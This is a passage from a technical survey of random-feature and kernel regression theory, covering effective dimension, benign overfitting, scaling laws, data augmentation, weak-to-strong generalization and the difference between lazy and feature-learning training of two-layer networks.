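A direction adds nearly 1 to this sum if its variance is far above λ, and almost nothing if its variance is far below λ. When all d variances are equal and λ is tiny, D is close to d.

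Misiakiewicz and Montanari give the risk of ridge regression for a general covariance matrix. (They reserve the name "effective dimension" for a different quantity.) The fit behaves as if it knew Σ exactly but used an effective penalty λ*, which solves

λ*·(n − D(λ*)) = λ,

where λ multiplies the squared length of the coefficients in the usual sum-of-squares loss. For isotropic inputs, this is the earlier equation for the shrinkage factor s. If λ = 0 and there are more directions than samples, the equation becomes D(λ*) = n. The effective penalty is then positive although the explicit one is zero, which is self-induced regularization in its general form.

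The fit multiplies the coefficient along direction k by eₖ/(eₖ + λ*). If D₂ is the sum of the squares of these factors, the variance is

τ²D₂/(n − D₂).

For n > d and no penalty, D₂ = d, and the variance reduces to the least-squares formula τ²d/(n − d). In general, let k* be the number of directions with variance at least λ*. Each adds between 1/4 and 1 to D₂. If the weaker directions together add little and D₂ is well below n, the variance is of order τ²k*/n.

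The bias is the sum of βₖ²·(λ*/(eₖ + λ*))² over all directions, divided by 1 − D₂/n, where βₖ² is the part of the target's variance that lies along direction k. Misiakiewicz and Montanari's theorem covers inputs that are linear combinations of independent coordinates with light tails, and some inputs built from dependent coordinates. Nonlinear random features don't satisfy the theorem's conditions, but Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that it predicts the features' behaviour correctly.

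### A power-law spectrum by hand

Suppose that there are infinitely many directions with variances eₖ = 1/k², that the target has βₖ² = 1/k³, and that τ² = 0.5. The target's total variance is 1.20. Replacing sums by integrals gives

D(λ*) ≈ ∫ dx/(1 + λ*x²) = π/(2√λ*), with x running from 0 to infinity.

In the same way, D₂ is about half of D, and the bias is about λ*/2. When D₂ is much smaller than n, the risk is then

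λ*/2 + τ²π/(4n√λ*).

The risk is smallest at λ* = (πτ²/(4n))^(2/3), where it equals 1.5λ*. The minimum risk falls like n^(−2/3) as n grows. The effective dimension grows like n^(1/3), because more data makes it worthwhile to estimate weaker directions.

| n | Effective dimension at the best λ* | Risk at the best λ* | Risk with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21 | 0.0079 | 0.50 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 0.0020 | 0.50 |
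| 64,000 | 85 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |

With 64 times as much data, the best risk falls by a factor of 16, compared with 64 under the d/n law. The raw dimension hardly matters, since cutting the spectrum off after 10,000 directions lowers the effective dimension at n = 1,000 by only 0.02. If those 10,000 directions had equal variances, ridge regression could recover at most a tenth of a randomly oriented target's variance from 1,000 samples, whatever the penalty.

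Replacing ridge regression with a different rule would gain little in this example. Ayme and Loureiro prove that if β is random, no rule that predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels has an average risk below τ²D/n. They compute D at the penalty level τ²/n, replacing each eigenvalue with the product of the input variance and the mean squared coefficient along that direction. A direction therefore counts only if the inputs vary along it and the target is likely to depend on it. If the coefficients in the example have random signs, these products are 1/k³, and the bound at n = 1,000 is 0.0074, just below ridge regression's 0.0079.

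### When an exact fit to noise does little harm

The last column of the table shows how much fitting every noisy label adds to the test error. Without a penalty, D equals n and D₂ is n/2, so the variance stays at τ² however large n is. For eₖ = k^(−α) with any α > 1, the same calculation gives a variance of τ²(α − 1).

With other spectra, an exact fit has much lower variance. Suppose that 20 directions have variance 1 and a million others have variance 0.000001 each. With 1,000 samples and no penalty, λ* is about 0.001 and D₂ is about 21, with the weak directions contributing only 1. The variance is 0.021τ², almost the same as for a fit to the 20 strong directions alone. If the same total weak variance is spread over only 2,000 directions, D₂ rises to 500 and the variance to τ².

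This is benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, describe such a fit as the sum of a simple component that is useful for prediction and a spiky component that fits the noise at the training inputs. With enough weak directions, the spiky component is close to zero at a new input.

The variance vanishes if k*/n tends to zero and the effective rank of the weak directions, (sum of eₖ)²/(sum of eₖ²), becomes much larger than n. The wide ReLU network of the earlier sections is an example. Its strong directions are the d linear functions, and most of its weak directions are about d²/2 quadratic functions. At d = 1,000, the weak directions have an effective rank of about 650,000, far more than n = 10,000 samples.

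A spectrum that does not change with n rarely allows benign overfitting, and no power law does. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that eigenvalues of 1/(k(log k)^b) with b > 1 are enough, but k*/n then falls only like 1/log n, so halving the bound on the variance requires squaring the sample size. Even when overfitting is benign, the fit loses any signal in the weak directions.

### How many random features are enough

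A finite first layer adds the question of how fast the width N must grow with n. Rudi and Rosasco's theorem, which the section on upper bounds introduced, answers it with two exponents. The effective dimension of the kernel grows at most like λ^(−γ), so γ = 1/α for a power law. The number r measures the smoothness of the target, and r ≥ 1/2 means that it has a finite kernel norm. For r between 1/2 and 1, ridge regression on random features reaches the risk n^(−2r/(2r+γ)), the best possible rate, with about

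n^((1+γ(2r−1))/(2r+γ))

features, up to a logarithm. The least favourable case, r = 1/2 and γ = 1, gives the earlier figure of √n log n features for a risk of order 1/√n. For a million samples this is about 14,000 features, apart from constants. Training cost falls from order n³ for exact kernel regression to order nN², about 5,000 times less.

The theorem requires every feature to stay below a fixed constant for all inputs and weights. Sinusoids satisfy this with the same constant in every dimension. A ReLU feature can be as large as √d when inputs have length √d and weight vectors have length one. It is bounded for each fixed d, but the constants in the theorem then grow with d, which is another reason the theorem is of little help in the high-dimensional limits.

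Wang (2026), in *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions*, extends the theory to misspecified targets, which have r < 1/2 and an infinite kernel norm. Earlier proofs required 2r + γ ≥ 1 because they bounded the leverage of a single input by its worst case, of order 1/λ. Wang proves a smaller bound of about λ^(−α₀), where α₀ lies between γ and 1 and measures how concentrated the kernel's eigenfunctions are. The optimal rate then holds whenever 2r + γ > α₀. If the eigenfunctions are uniformly bounded, α₀ equals γ and the rate holds for every r between 0 and 1. The noise needs only three finite moments, although n must be larger in that case.

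The result doesn't always save computation. For r < 1/2, it requires about n^(1/(2r+γ)) features drawn from the usual distribution, which is more than n when 2r + γ < 1. With r = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the exponent is 1.43. Sampling adapted to the data can reduce the exponent to γ/(2r + γ), or 0.71 in this example, but requires knowing which features matter for the input distribution.

### Formulas without the input dimension

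These rates leave out the constants. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024) derived a formula for the risk itself in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, restate it. The eigenvalues eₖ are now those of the infinitely wide network's kernel, and each "direction" is an eigenfunction, such as a polynomial of the input. After some algebra, the equation for the effective penalty becomes

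λ = λ*·(n − D)·(1 − D/N), with D = D(λ*).

The only change from ridge regression is the factor 1 − D/N. Without a penalty, D equals the smaller of n and N, so a network can never estimate more directions than it has samples or neurons. The variance is

τ²M/(n − M), with M = D₂ + (D − D₂)²/(N − D₂).

For N < n and no penalty, M is N, which gives the familiar τ²N/(n − N). The bias is

(1/(1 − M/n)) · Σₖ βₖ²·(λ*² + qλ*eₖ)/(eₖ + λ*)², with q = (D − D₂)/(N − D₂),

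where Σₖ is a sum over the directions. A very wide network has q = 0 and M = D₂, as in kernel ridge regression.

In the power-law example with n = 1,000, suppose λ is adjusted at each width so that λ* stays at the value that is best for infinite width. The risk is 0.0103 with 100 neurons, 0.0081 with 1,000 and 0.0079 with infinitely many. The risk with 100 neurons is this close to the infinite-width risk because the fit estimates only about 21 directions.

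Neither d nor a fixed ratio such as d/n appears in these formulas. They hold at finite n and N for each fixed target, even when the number of directions is infinite. Under suitable conditions on the spectrum and the penalty, the relative error shrinks roughly like 1/√n + 1/√N, so the formulas stay accurate as the risk tends to zero. The main assumption is that quadratic expressions in the eigenfunctions stay close to their averages, for both random inputs and random weights. Many nonlinear features do not satisfy this assumption exactly, but Wu and colleagues cite numerical evidence that the predictions remain accurate for them.

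Power laws for the eigenvalues and the target turn the formula into scaling laws. Let eₖ = k^(−α) and βₖ² = k^(−(1+2αr)), and suppose that D grows like n^z, where the penalty and the width determine z. The variance then falls like n^(z−1), and in a very wide network the bias falls like n^(−2αrz) for r ≤ 1. The two are balanced at z = 1/(1 + 2αr), with risk

n^(−2αr/(1+2αr)).

This is also the minimax rate. For r > 1, ridge regression performs no better than for r = 1, because its shrinkage is too gradual to exploit the extra smoothness. The worked example has α = 2 and r = 1/2, so its exponent is 2/3, and any width growing at least as fast as n^(1/3) achieves this rate. The bounded-feature theorem requires n^(2/3) features in the same case. The difference comes from the concentration assumption, which rules out important but rarely drawn features.

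### Tests on real data

In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets with a teacher-student model*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) tested formulas of this kind on regression and classification with image data. They estimated the covariances from the data, treated the features as Gaussian, and found that the formulas could reproduce measured learning curves. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) studied kernels taken from realistic neural networks and found that a classical estimator, which corrects the training error for the number of fitted directions, predicted the test error well.

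Such comparisons usually require the eigenvalues of a large kernel matrix. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) use only the covariance matrix of the inputs and a polynomial decomposition of the target in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*. They propose that the kernel's eigenfunctions are close to products of Hermite polynomials along the principal directions of the data. Under this approximation, the eigenvalue of each product is a constant that depends on its total degree, multiplied by the variance along each direction raised to the degree of the polynomial in that direction.

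This rule changes the order in which a kernel method learns functions. For isotropic inputs, it learns all linear functions before any quadratic one. If the leading direction instead holds 10% of the variance, the quadratic function of that direction has eigenvalue 0.159 × 0.1² = 0.0016 for the ReLU kernel. A linear function of a direction with variance share v has eigenvalue 0.25v, so the network learns this quadratic function before the linear function of any direction that holds less than 0.64% of the variance.

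Karkada and colleagues tested the rule on images from CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet. The predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions closely matched those computed from kernel matrices, and the predicted learning curves also matched closely. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, the rule also gave the right constant factor in the number of samples needed. The proof covers only Gaussian inputs and two limiting kinds of kernel, so the agreement on images is an empirical finding. This finding also concerns kernel regression, which corresponds to infinite width.

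Wu and colleagues tested the finite-width theory on MNIST, using error-function features and ten runs per setting. The measured errors followed the formulas. They estimated the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients from a large data set, so the test shows that these statistics determine the error, but not that the error can be predicted from a small training set alone.

### Data augmentation as a penalty on chosen directions

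Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as noisy or partly masked images. In *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026) derive the test error for ridge regression on frozen features when the number of features grows at most in proportion to n. Their loss gives weight 1 − a to the original examples and weight a to the average over all altered copies.

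In the simplest case, the alterations leave the labels and the average features unchanged, and augmentation adds the matrix aΛ to the ridge penalty λI, where Λ is the covariance that the alterations create in the features. Augmentation helps if Λ is large in directions that don't affect the target, and hurts if Λ is large in directions that do.

In a synthetic test, the inputs had 1,000 dimensions, with the variance of the kth dimension proportional to 1/k. One random network generated the labels and a different one supplied the 700 features for the fit. Replacing random input coordinates with noise lowered the error for every λ from 0.01 to 1. At λ = 0.05, nearly all of the gain came from lower variance. The bias hardly rose unless the augmentation was very strong, because most of the bias already came from the mismatch between the two networks.

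Morisset and colleagues also removed the central 5 × 5 pixels from MNIST images and predicted them from the other 759. They augmented the data with noise, random masking or both, with λ = 0.001 and a up to 0.75. With raw pixels as features, the formulas were almost indistinguishable from the measured errors. With nonlinear features, the two differed visibly near the peak of the error curve. All three kinds of augmentation improved on plain ridge regression when data were scarce.

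That comparison is not entirely fair to ridge regression, because the baseline fixed λ at 0.001. For raw pixels, added noise with standard deviation 0.25 gives Λ = 0.0625·I, so at a = 0.5 the method is exactly ridge regression with λ = 0.032. Masking penalizes some pixels more than others, so a larger λ cannot reproduce its effect.

The proven error bound scales as λ^(−9/2)/√n. At λ = 0.01 this is 10⁹/√n, so the accuracy in these experiments is much better than the theorem guarantees. The theory also leaves out the effect of augmentation on the features, which in an ordinary network are also trained on the altered examples.

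### A student trained on a weaker teacher's labels

In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns only from a weaker model's labels but becomes more accurate than its teacher. The original experiments fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2 model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the effect with random features. The teacher has N neurons and unlimited noise-free data, so its only error comes from its finite width. The student is infinitely wide and learns the teacher's predictions by gradient descent with early stopping.

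A linear target shows why stopping early helps. As in the section on width, the teacher's average prediction is s times the target, and the teacher's error is 1 − s for a target of variance one. Of this, (1 − s)² comes from the shrinkage and s(1 − s) from random errors, most of which are functions of higher degree. The student learns linear functions in time of order d, up to logarithms, but needs time of order d² to learn quadratic ones. If training stops between these times, the student reproduces the shrunken target but few of the random errors, so its error is close to (1 − s)². If training continues, the student eventually reproduces the teacher.

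The student's error thus approaches the square of the teacher's, and Medvedev and colleagues proved that it cannot fall below that. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that ReLU networks reach this limit when the target consists of a single polynomial degree, assuming that the features behave like Gaussian ones. For a teacher with 100 ReLU neurons per input dimension, whose error is about 0.4% of a linear target's variance, the student's limit is about 0.0013%. The improvement can be smaller for targets that mix several degrees, because each degree has its own best stopping time.

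Wu and colleagues study a teacher and a student that both have finite samples, finite widths and ridge penalties. They find that a student can improve the exponent of the scaling law only if it estimates fewer directions than its teacher. If the teacher's error is mostly variance, a student with a suitable penalty and width always improves it. If the error is mostly bias, improvement is possible only under narrower conditions, which include a student wider than its teacher and r > 1/2. No student improves on the exponent of an optimally tuned teacher.

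In an extreme case of the power-law example, a very wide teacher without a penalty fits all its noisy labels, and its risk stays at 0.50 for every n. A wide student trained with a well-chosen penalty on at least as many inputs, labelled by this teacher, has a risk that falls like n^(−2/3), the same rate as if it had been trained on the true labels with the best penalty. Simulations with 20,000 directions and 25 runs per setting confirmed this kind of recovery. The theorem for the student is weaker than the one for the teacher because it bounds the formula's absolute error rather than its relative error, so it may not cover cases where the student's risk is very small.

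In both models the student corrects a defect of the teacher, either its small width or its poor regularization. Teacher and student draw their features from the same distribution, whereas GPT-4 had already learned features that differed from GPT-2's before it was trained on GPT-2's labels.

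## What changes when the first layer is trained

When the first layer is frozen and n is of order d, a network learns only the linear part of its target. Training the first layer can remove this limit, depending on the target and on how far the weights move from their random start. In lazy training the weights barely move and the network still behaves like a kernel method, while in feature learning they adapt to the task.

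### A linear target and a start near zero

In their 2020 paper, Ba and colleagues also solved the reverse problem, in which only the first layer is trained and the output weights stay fixed at ±1/√N with random signs. They used gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) with no penalty, Gaussian inputs and a linear target, and let d, n and N grow in proportion. If the first-layer weights start close enough to zero, the limiting risk equals that of least squares on the raw inputs, which is about τ²d/n when d/n is small, regardless of the width N. With d = 1,000 and n = 5,000, this risk is 0.25τ², whereas a frozen ReLU layer with 10,000 neurons has a variance of 1.20τ², and one with 5,000 neurons is at the peak.

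The peak disappears because the network stays almost linear throughout training. Suppose for simplicity that σ(0) = 0. Near zero, σ(u) ≈ σ′(0)u, so the network computes β̂·x with β̂ = σ′(0) Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ. The gradient for neuron i is then aᵢ times a vector that is the same for all neurons. The weights start at zero, so wᵢ = aᵢv for every neuron. Since the aᵢ² add up to one, β̂ = σ′(0)v, and v follows the path of gradient descent for ordinary linear regression, regardless of the number of neurons. Each wᵢ has length ‖v‖/√N, so wᵢ·x remains small and the linear approximation stays accurate.

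Training this network amounts to inverting XᵀX, the d × d matrix of the inputs, instead of a matrix of N random features. The variance therefore still diverges at d = n, but not at N = n.

The theorem requires the activation to be smooth, Lipschitz and monotone, with a nonzero slope at zero and a derivative that approaches its limits exponentially fast on both sides. The slope at zero supplies the linear part. Smoothness and the derivative's fast convergence keep the gradient from changing abruptly, so a training path that starts near zero stays close to the one that starts at zero. The logistic sigmoid and SoftPlus, a smooth version of ReLU, satisfy these conditions. ReLU fails them because it has a kink at zero, where the proof uses a linear approximation. For ReLU, Ba and colleagues give only a heuristic argument, which assumes symmetric data.

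They also trained ReLU networks on a target computed by another ReLU network with d neurons. As the width grew, the risk peaked when they trained the output layer, but not when they trained the first layer. The theorem covers only linear targets, and in its setting the trained network is linear, like the regression it matches.

### A large start and lazy training

When the random initial weights are much larger, training changes each weight by only a negligible fraction of its initial size. The network is then close to a linear combination of its neural tangent features, which are the Nd products of σ′(wᵢ·x) with the coordinates of x. Ba and colleagues also computed the risk for this case, using pairs of neurons that cancel each other so that the initial output is zero.

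Frozen-feature theory carries over with one changed constant. For two different inputs, the kernel of these tangent features is about E[σ′(G)]²·x·x′, where G is a standard Gaussian. On the diagonal, it has an extra term proportional to the variance of σ′(G). The kernel matrix therefore has the same form as for frozen features, and the formulas for a very wide frozen network apply after replacing 1/ζ² with

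m = E[σ′(G)²]/E[σ′(G)]² − 1.

(The variance printed in the paper is half of what these formulas give. This appears to be a misprint, because it does not reduce to the least-squares variance when σ is linear.)

For erf(u/√2), m is 0.155, about three times 1/ζ², which is 0.047. The next table compares the limiting risks for this activation, with F1² = 1 and τ² = 0.5.

| Training | n = d | n = 10d |
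|---|---|---|
| First layer, start near zero | infinite | 0.056 |
| First layer, large start (lazy) | 0.61 | 0.054 |
| Output layer only, very wide network | 1.03 | 0.055 |

All three risks are close to τ²d/n with ten samples per dimension, but with one sample per dimension they depend on the strength of the self-induced regularization.

The lazy network's risk does not depend on width either, because Nd is far larger than n when N, d and n grow in proportion. A peak could occur only near Nd = n, which is five neurons when d = 1,000 and n = 5,000. Other lazy models can still have peaks. According to *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025), Adlam and Pennington found triple descent for a tangent kernel in the proportional regime.

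Lazy analysis can also show that training does little harm. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, prove this for a wide network whose layers are all trained by stochastic gradient descent with a small learning rate. At some step, its expected loss is at most ε above that of any random-feature network with the same initial first layer and sufficiently small output weights. The trained network can therefore learn polynomials of bounded degree. However, for quadratic polynomials in ten dimensions and an activation with slope at most 1, the theorem requires more than 10¹⁰⁰ neurons.

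### A single neuron that random features cannot match

Yehudai and Shamir argue that random features nevertheless cannot explain the success of trained networks. Their target is one ReLU neuron, max(w*·x + b*, 0), with Gaussian inputs. Gradient methods can learn such a neuron efficiently with a network that consists of one trainable neuron. Yet for every w* of length d³ and a suitable offset b* of size at most 6d⁴ + 1, random features reach a squared error of 1/50 only if

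N · maxᵢ|aᵢ| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0, with overwhelming probability over the random weights. Either the width or the largest output weight must be exponential in d. The bound also covers deeper random networks, provided that their first layer applies a random linear map.

The proof builds a periodic wave ψ(w·x) by adding about 6d² shifted ReLUs. For a random vector w of norm d, any fixed function has an exponentially small average squared correlation with this wave. A moderate number of random features with moderate weights therefore cannot match every ReLU. If they could, they could also match the wave, which these small correlations rule out.

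The theorem requires very high relative accuracy. The standard deviation of w*·x is d³, so the target's variance can be of order d⁶, and an error of 1/50 is then a tiny fraction of it. For a ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length one and no offset, the linear and quadratic parts make up about 97% of the variance. A frozen network can therefore learn most of this neuron with somewhat more than d² samples and neurons. The exponential growth arises when the approximation must become more accurate as d grows, because each further polynomial degree multiplies the samples and neurons needed by another factor of d.

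### Quadratic targets and narrow networks

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, compare three kinds of training at moderate accuracy. The target is b₀ + x·Bx with a symmetric matrix B, the inputs are Gaussian, and the activation is quadratic. They assume unlimited data, so the remaining error comes from the width alone. Let q = N/d, and let t = (tr B)²/(d‖B‖²), where ‖B‖² is the sum of B's squared entries. As a fraction of the target's variance, the limiting risk is

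- 1 − t·q/(1 + q) for random features,
- (1 − q)² + t·q(1 − q) for tangent features when q < 1, and zero when q ≥ 1,
- the share of ‖B‖² outside the N largest eigenvalues for a fully trained network.

The formula for the trained network's risk holds when B has no negative eigenvalues. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent with the output weights fixed at 1 reaches this risk in the limit of small steps and long training.

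In their simulations, d was 450 and B was diagonal with exponentially distributed entries, so t was about 1/2. The formulas give the following fractions for such a matrix.

| N/d | Random features | Tangent features | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| very large | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The trained network finds the eigenvectors of B with the largest eigenvalues and uses its neurons to fit the target along them. Tangent features can fit the target only along their random initial directions, and random features capture little beyond the trace of B. If the target is (u·x)² for one unit vector u, a single trained neuron represents it exactly. A tangent model with half as many neurons as input dimensions leaves 25% of the variance unexplained, and random features leave nearly all of it. The ratio between the risks is therefore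 unbounded.

Tangent and full training differ in risk only when N < d, and the size of the gap depends on B. If B is a multiple of the identity, all directions matter equally and both risks are 1 − N/d, so learning the features gives no advantage over the tangent model.

Random features would also do well if their weights came from the right distribution. If the covariance Γ of the weight vectors is proportional to B, the risk of a network with N much larger than d tends to zero. Choosing this Γ requires knowing the target, and training the first layer is a way to learn about it from data.

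### One hidden direction and the number of samples

The difference in sample size is clearest for single-index targets, f*(x) = g(θ·x), where θ is an unknown unit vector. If g is a polynomial of degree k, the unknowns are the d coordinates of θ and a few coefficients, so about d samples contain enough information to estimate them. A network with a frozen first layer cannot use this structure and needs about d^k samples, as it would for a general polynomial of degree k.

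Gradient training needs more samples to find θ when g has a higher information exponent p, which is the lowest degree above zero with a nonzero coefficient in g's Hermite expansion. A neuron's gradient depends on the correlation between the labels and functions of the input. At a random start, w·θ is about 1/√d, and the part of the gradient that points towards θ is of order (1/√d)^(p−1). For p > 2, gradient descent that uses each sample once needs about d^(p−1) samples to find θ. The cubic g(u) = u³ − 3u has p = 3, so finding θ takes about d² samples.

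Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that reusing the same samples removes this obstacle. They train a two-layer network with a variant of stochastic gradient descent on the squared loss. For every polynomial g, d samples are enough, up to powers of log d and a constant that depends on the degree of g.

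The reason is visible in two steps on one sample (x, y), starting from w = 0 with learning rate η. If only the part of the loss that involves the label counts, the first step sets w = ησ′(0)y·x. In the second step, the neuron's input is ησ′(0)‖x‖²y, so the gradient contains

y·σ′(ησ′(0)‖x‖²y)·x.

The label now enters through a nonlinear function. For g(u) = u³ − 3u, the product y·(θ·x) averages to zero, but y³·(θ·x) averages to 324 for noise-free labels. Correlating the inputs with the cubed label therefore reveals the direction θ.

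The generative exponent p* is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. It is at most 2 for every polynomial but can be larger for other functions. Lee and colleagues prove that about d^(p*−1) samples suffice when p* is at least 2.

They also trained ReLU networks with 1,024 neurons on this cubic and averaged the results over ten runs. Networks trained with repeated steps on one fixed data set reached a low test error with a number of samples roughly proportional to d. With fresh batches of eight samples, the neurons failed to align with θ even after on the order of d² samples.

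The proof uses a more artificial setup than the experiment. The first layer is trained before the output layer, the neurons have different polynomial activations, and the inputs are isotropic Gaussian. The width only needs to grow like a power of log d, so the advantage over frozen features does not come from a larger network.

### What one large gradient step achieves

A single step already shows how a trained layer escapes the linear limit. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, update the first layer once and then fit the output weights by ridge regression on n fresh samples. The first gradient is close to a matrix of rank one. Every neuron moves along the same direction,

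b = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ,

by an amount proportional to its initial output weight aᵢ. This direction is a rough estimate of the target's linear part β. For labels with mean zero, its squared error is about (d/n)(F1² + F*² + τ²), so d/n also controls how well the first step finds the right direction. If F1² = F*², the labels have no noise and n = 5d, the squared cosine of the angle between b and β is about 1/(1 + 0.4), or 0.71.

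The effect of training the first layer depends on the step size. With a learning rate that stays fixed as N grows, Gaussian equivalence still holds for odd activations. The updated features lower the risk, but not below F*², and the gain disappears as N/d tends to infinity. The same bound applies after any fixed number of such steps.

With a learning rate of order √N, the update is as large as the initial weights. For a single-index target, neuron i then receives an input close to κᵢ(θ·x) + wᵢ·x, where wᵢ is its initial weight vector and κᵢ depends on aᵢ. Averaging many neurons with similar κᵢ removes the random term wᵢ·x and leaves a smooth nonlinear function of θ·x. Let A be the smallest mean squared error with which such an average can match the target. For bounded activations, a suitable ridge penalty and enough samples per dimension, Ba and colleagues prove that the risk is at most

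10A + C(√(A·d/n) + d/n)

for some constant C. If the activation and g are both the error function erf(u), the choice κ = √3 gives A = 0, and the risk is of order d/n. A frozen network on this target cannot do better than F*² ≈ 0.040, about 9% of the target's variance, while n is of order d.

Unlike the frozen-layer formula, this is an upper bound with an unspecified constant, so it guarantees an improvement only when A is well below F*². When the network's activation and the target's link function are both tanh, Ba and colleagues prove that the risk falls below F*², but not that it tends to zero.

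In *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) extend the analysis to targets that depend on several directions. With a batch of order d samples, one large step can learn only a single direction. Two targets in 256 dimensions, with 4, 8 or 16 samples per dimension, illustrate the consequence.

For the target x₁ + x₁x₂, the step learns the direction x₁. Given x₁, the product x₁x₂ is linear in x₂, so ridge regression can fit it, and the test error falls far below that of random features. For the target x₁ + x₂x₃, the step also learns x₁, but this does not help fit x₂x₃, so the trained network does no better than the frozen one.

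In further steps, each on a fresh batch of order d samples, the network can learn new directions if the target is linear in them once the earlier directions are known. For the target x₁ + x₁x₂, it can learn x₂ in the second step. For x₁ + x₂x₃, it cannot learn x₂ or x₃ in any fixed number of such steps, and learning them requires a batch of at least order d².

*Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) gives an exact description of the second step when d, n and N are proportional. The two learning rates grow like N^α₁ and N^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2. The second step then adds ⌊α₂/(1/2 − α₁)⌋ learned directions to the weight matrix, which is two for α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.45.

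If the second step uses fresh samples, these directions align only with parts of the target that have a linear component. If it reuses the first batch, they can also align with parts that have none, given suitable learning rates. This result confirms that the mechanism Lee and colleagues use in narrow networks also works in wide ones. The theorem assumes polynomial activations and targets, and it describes the weights but does not give the test error.

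### Exact results for fully trained networks

Most exact results for networks trained to convergence are for quadratic activations. With output weights fixed at 1, such a network computes x·Mx, where M = Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ. A ridge penalty on the first layer is then proportional to the trace of M, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. Because none of these are negative, the trace equals the nuclear norm, and penalizing it favours matrices of low rank. According to *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, Erba and colleagues identified this kind of training with compressed sensing, the recovery of simple signals from few measurements.

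The identification explains the saving in samples, since a quadratic target of rank r has about rd free coefficients, compared with about d²/2 for a general one. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) extends the study of quadratic networks to data with a power-law structure and derives how the trained network's test error scales jointly with width and sample size.

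*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) studies targets that are two-layer networks whose number of neurons is proportional to d. It calculates the smallest error any method can achieve, using a heuristic argument that agrees with simulations. If the importance of the target's neurons follows a power law with exponent β > 1/2, the optimal error first falls like n^(1/(2β)−1) and later like 1/n.

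A rough count gives the same exponents. Suppose the k-th neuron contributes a variance of k^(−2β). Estimating its d weights adds an error of about d/n, so the neuron becomes learnable when k^(−2β) exceeds d/n. At fixed d, the number of learnable neurons therefore grows like n^(1/(2β)), and their total estimation error is of order n^(1/(2β)−1). The unlearned neurons contribute an error of the same order. Once all neurons are learnable, their number stops growing and the error falls like 1/n. For β = 1, the rate changes from n^(−1/2) to n^(−1).

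This resembles the effective dimension of a kernel method, except that it counts neurons of the target, each with d weights, instead of fixed directions in the data. In experiments, networks trained with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, came close to the optimal rates when their width was near the number of learnable neurons.

### Two kinds of infinite width

The scaling of the output determines whether the first layer of an infinitely wide network adapts to the data. If the output is N^(−1/2) Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), a coordinated change of size 1/√N in every neuron changes the output by an amount of order one. The first-layer weights therefore need to change very little, and the limit is a kernel method. This is the lazy regime. If the prefactor is 1/N instead, every neuron has to change by an amount of order one to have the same effect. Under this mean-field scaling, the distribution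 of the first-layer weights adapts to the data even as N tends to infinity.

*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) shows that this choice of scaling can decide whether polynomially many samples in d are enough. At mean-field scaling, an infinitely wide network learns a target to vanishing error from polynomially many samples exactly when some network of polynomial width and weight size computes the target to vanishing error. This equivalence fails under the lazy scaling. Earlier results cited there show that kernel methods need more than polynomially many samples to learn parities, which record whether an even or odd number of selected input bits equal −1. A small network can compute a parity because the parity depends only on the sum of the selected bits.

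The proof measures a target's complexity by its reduced entropy,

s = −(1/N) log P(error ≤ ε) as N tends to infinity,

where P is the probability that random weights drawn from the prior already achieve the required accuracy. If a small accurate network exists, making many noisy copies of each of its neurons gives a wide network with similar predictions, and the cost per neuron in log-probability is only polynomial in d. Conversely, if s is polynomial in d, Vaintrob and Hänni select polynomially many neurons from the infinite network. They keep each neuron's component in the few directions that depend strongly on the data and redraw the rest from the prior. The resulting small network agrees with the infinite one, up to a small error, at every input.

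The theorem assumes a bounded, Lipschitz and non-polynomial activation, which excludes ReLU, and inputs drawn uniformly from the vectors with ±1 coordinates. The number of layers is fixed, and the exponents of the polynomials depend on it. The learner samples weights from a Bayesian posterior that favours low training error, so the result does not guarantee that gradient descent finds a solution in reasonable time. The theorem also does not distinguish between d and d¹⁰ samples, since both are polynomial in d, so it cannot be used to determine when a trained network achieves a risk of order d/n.
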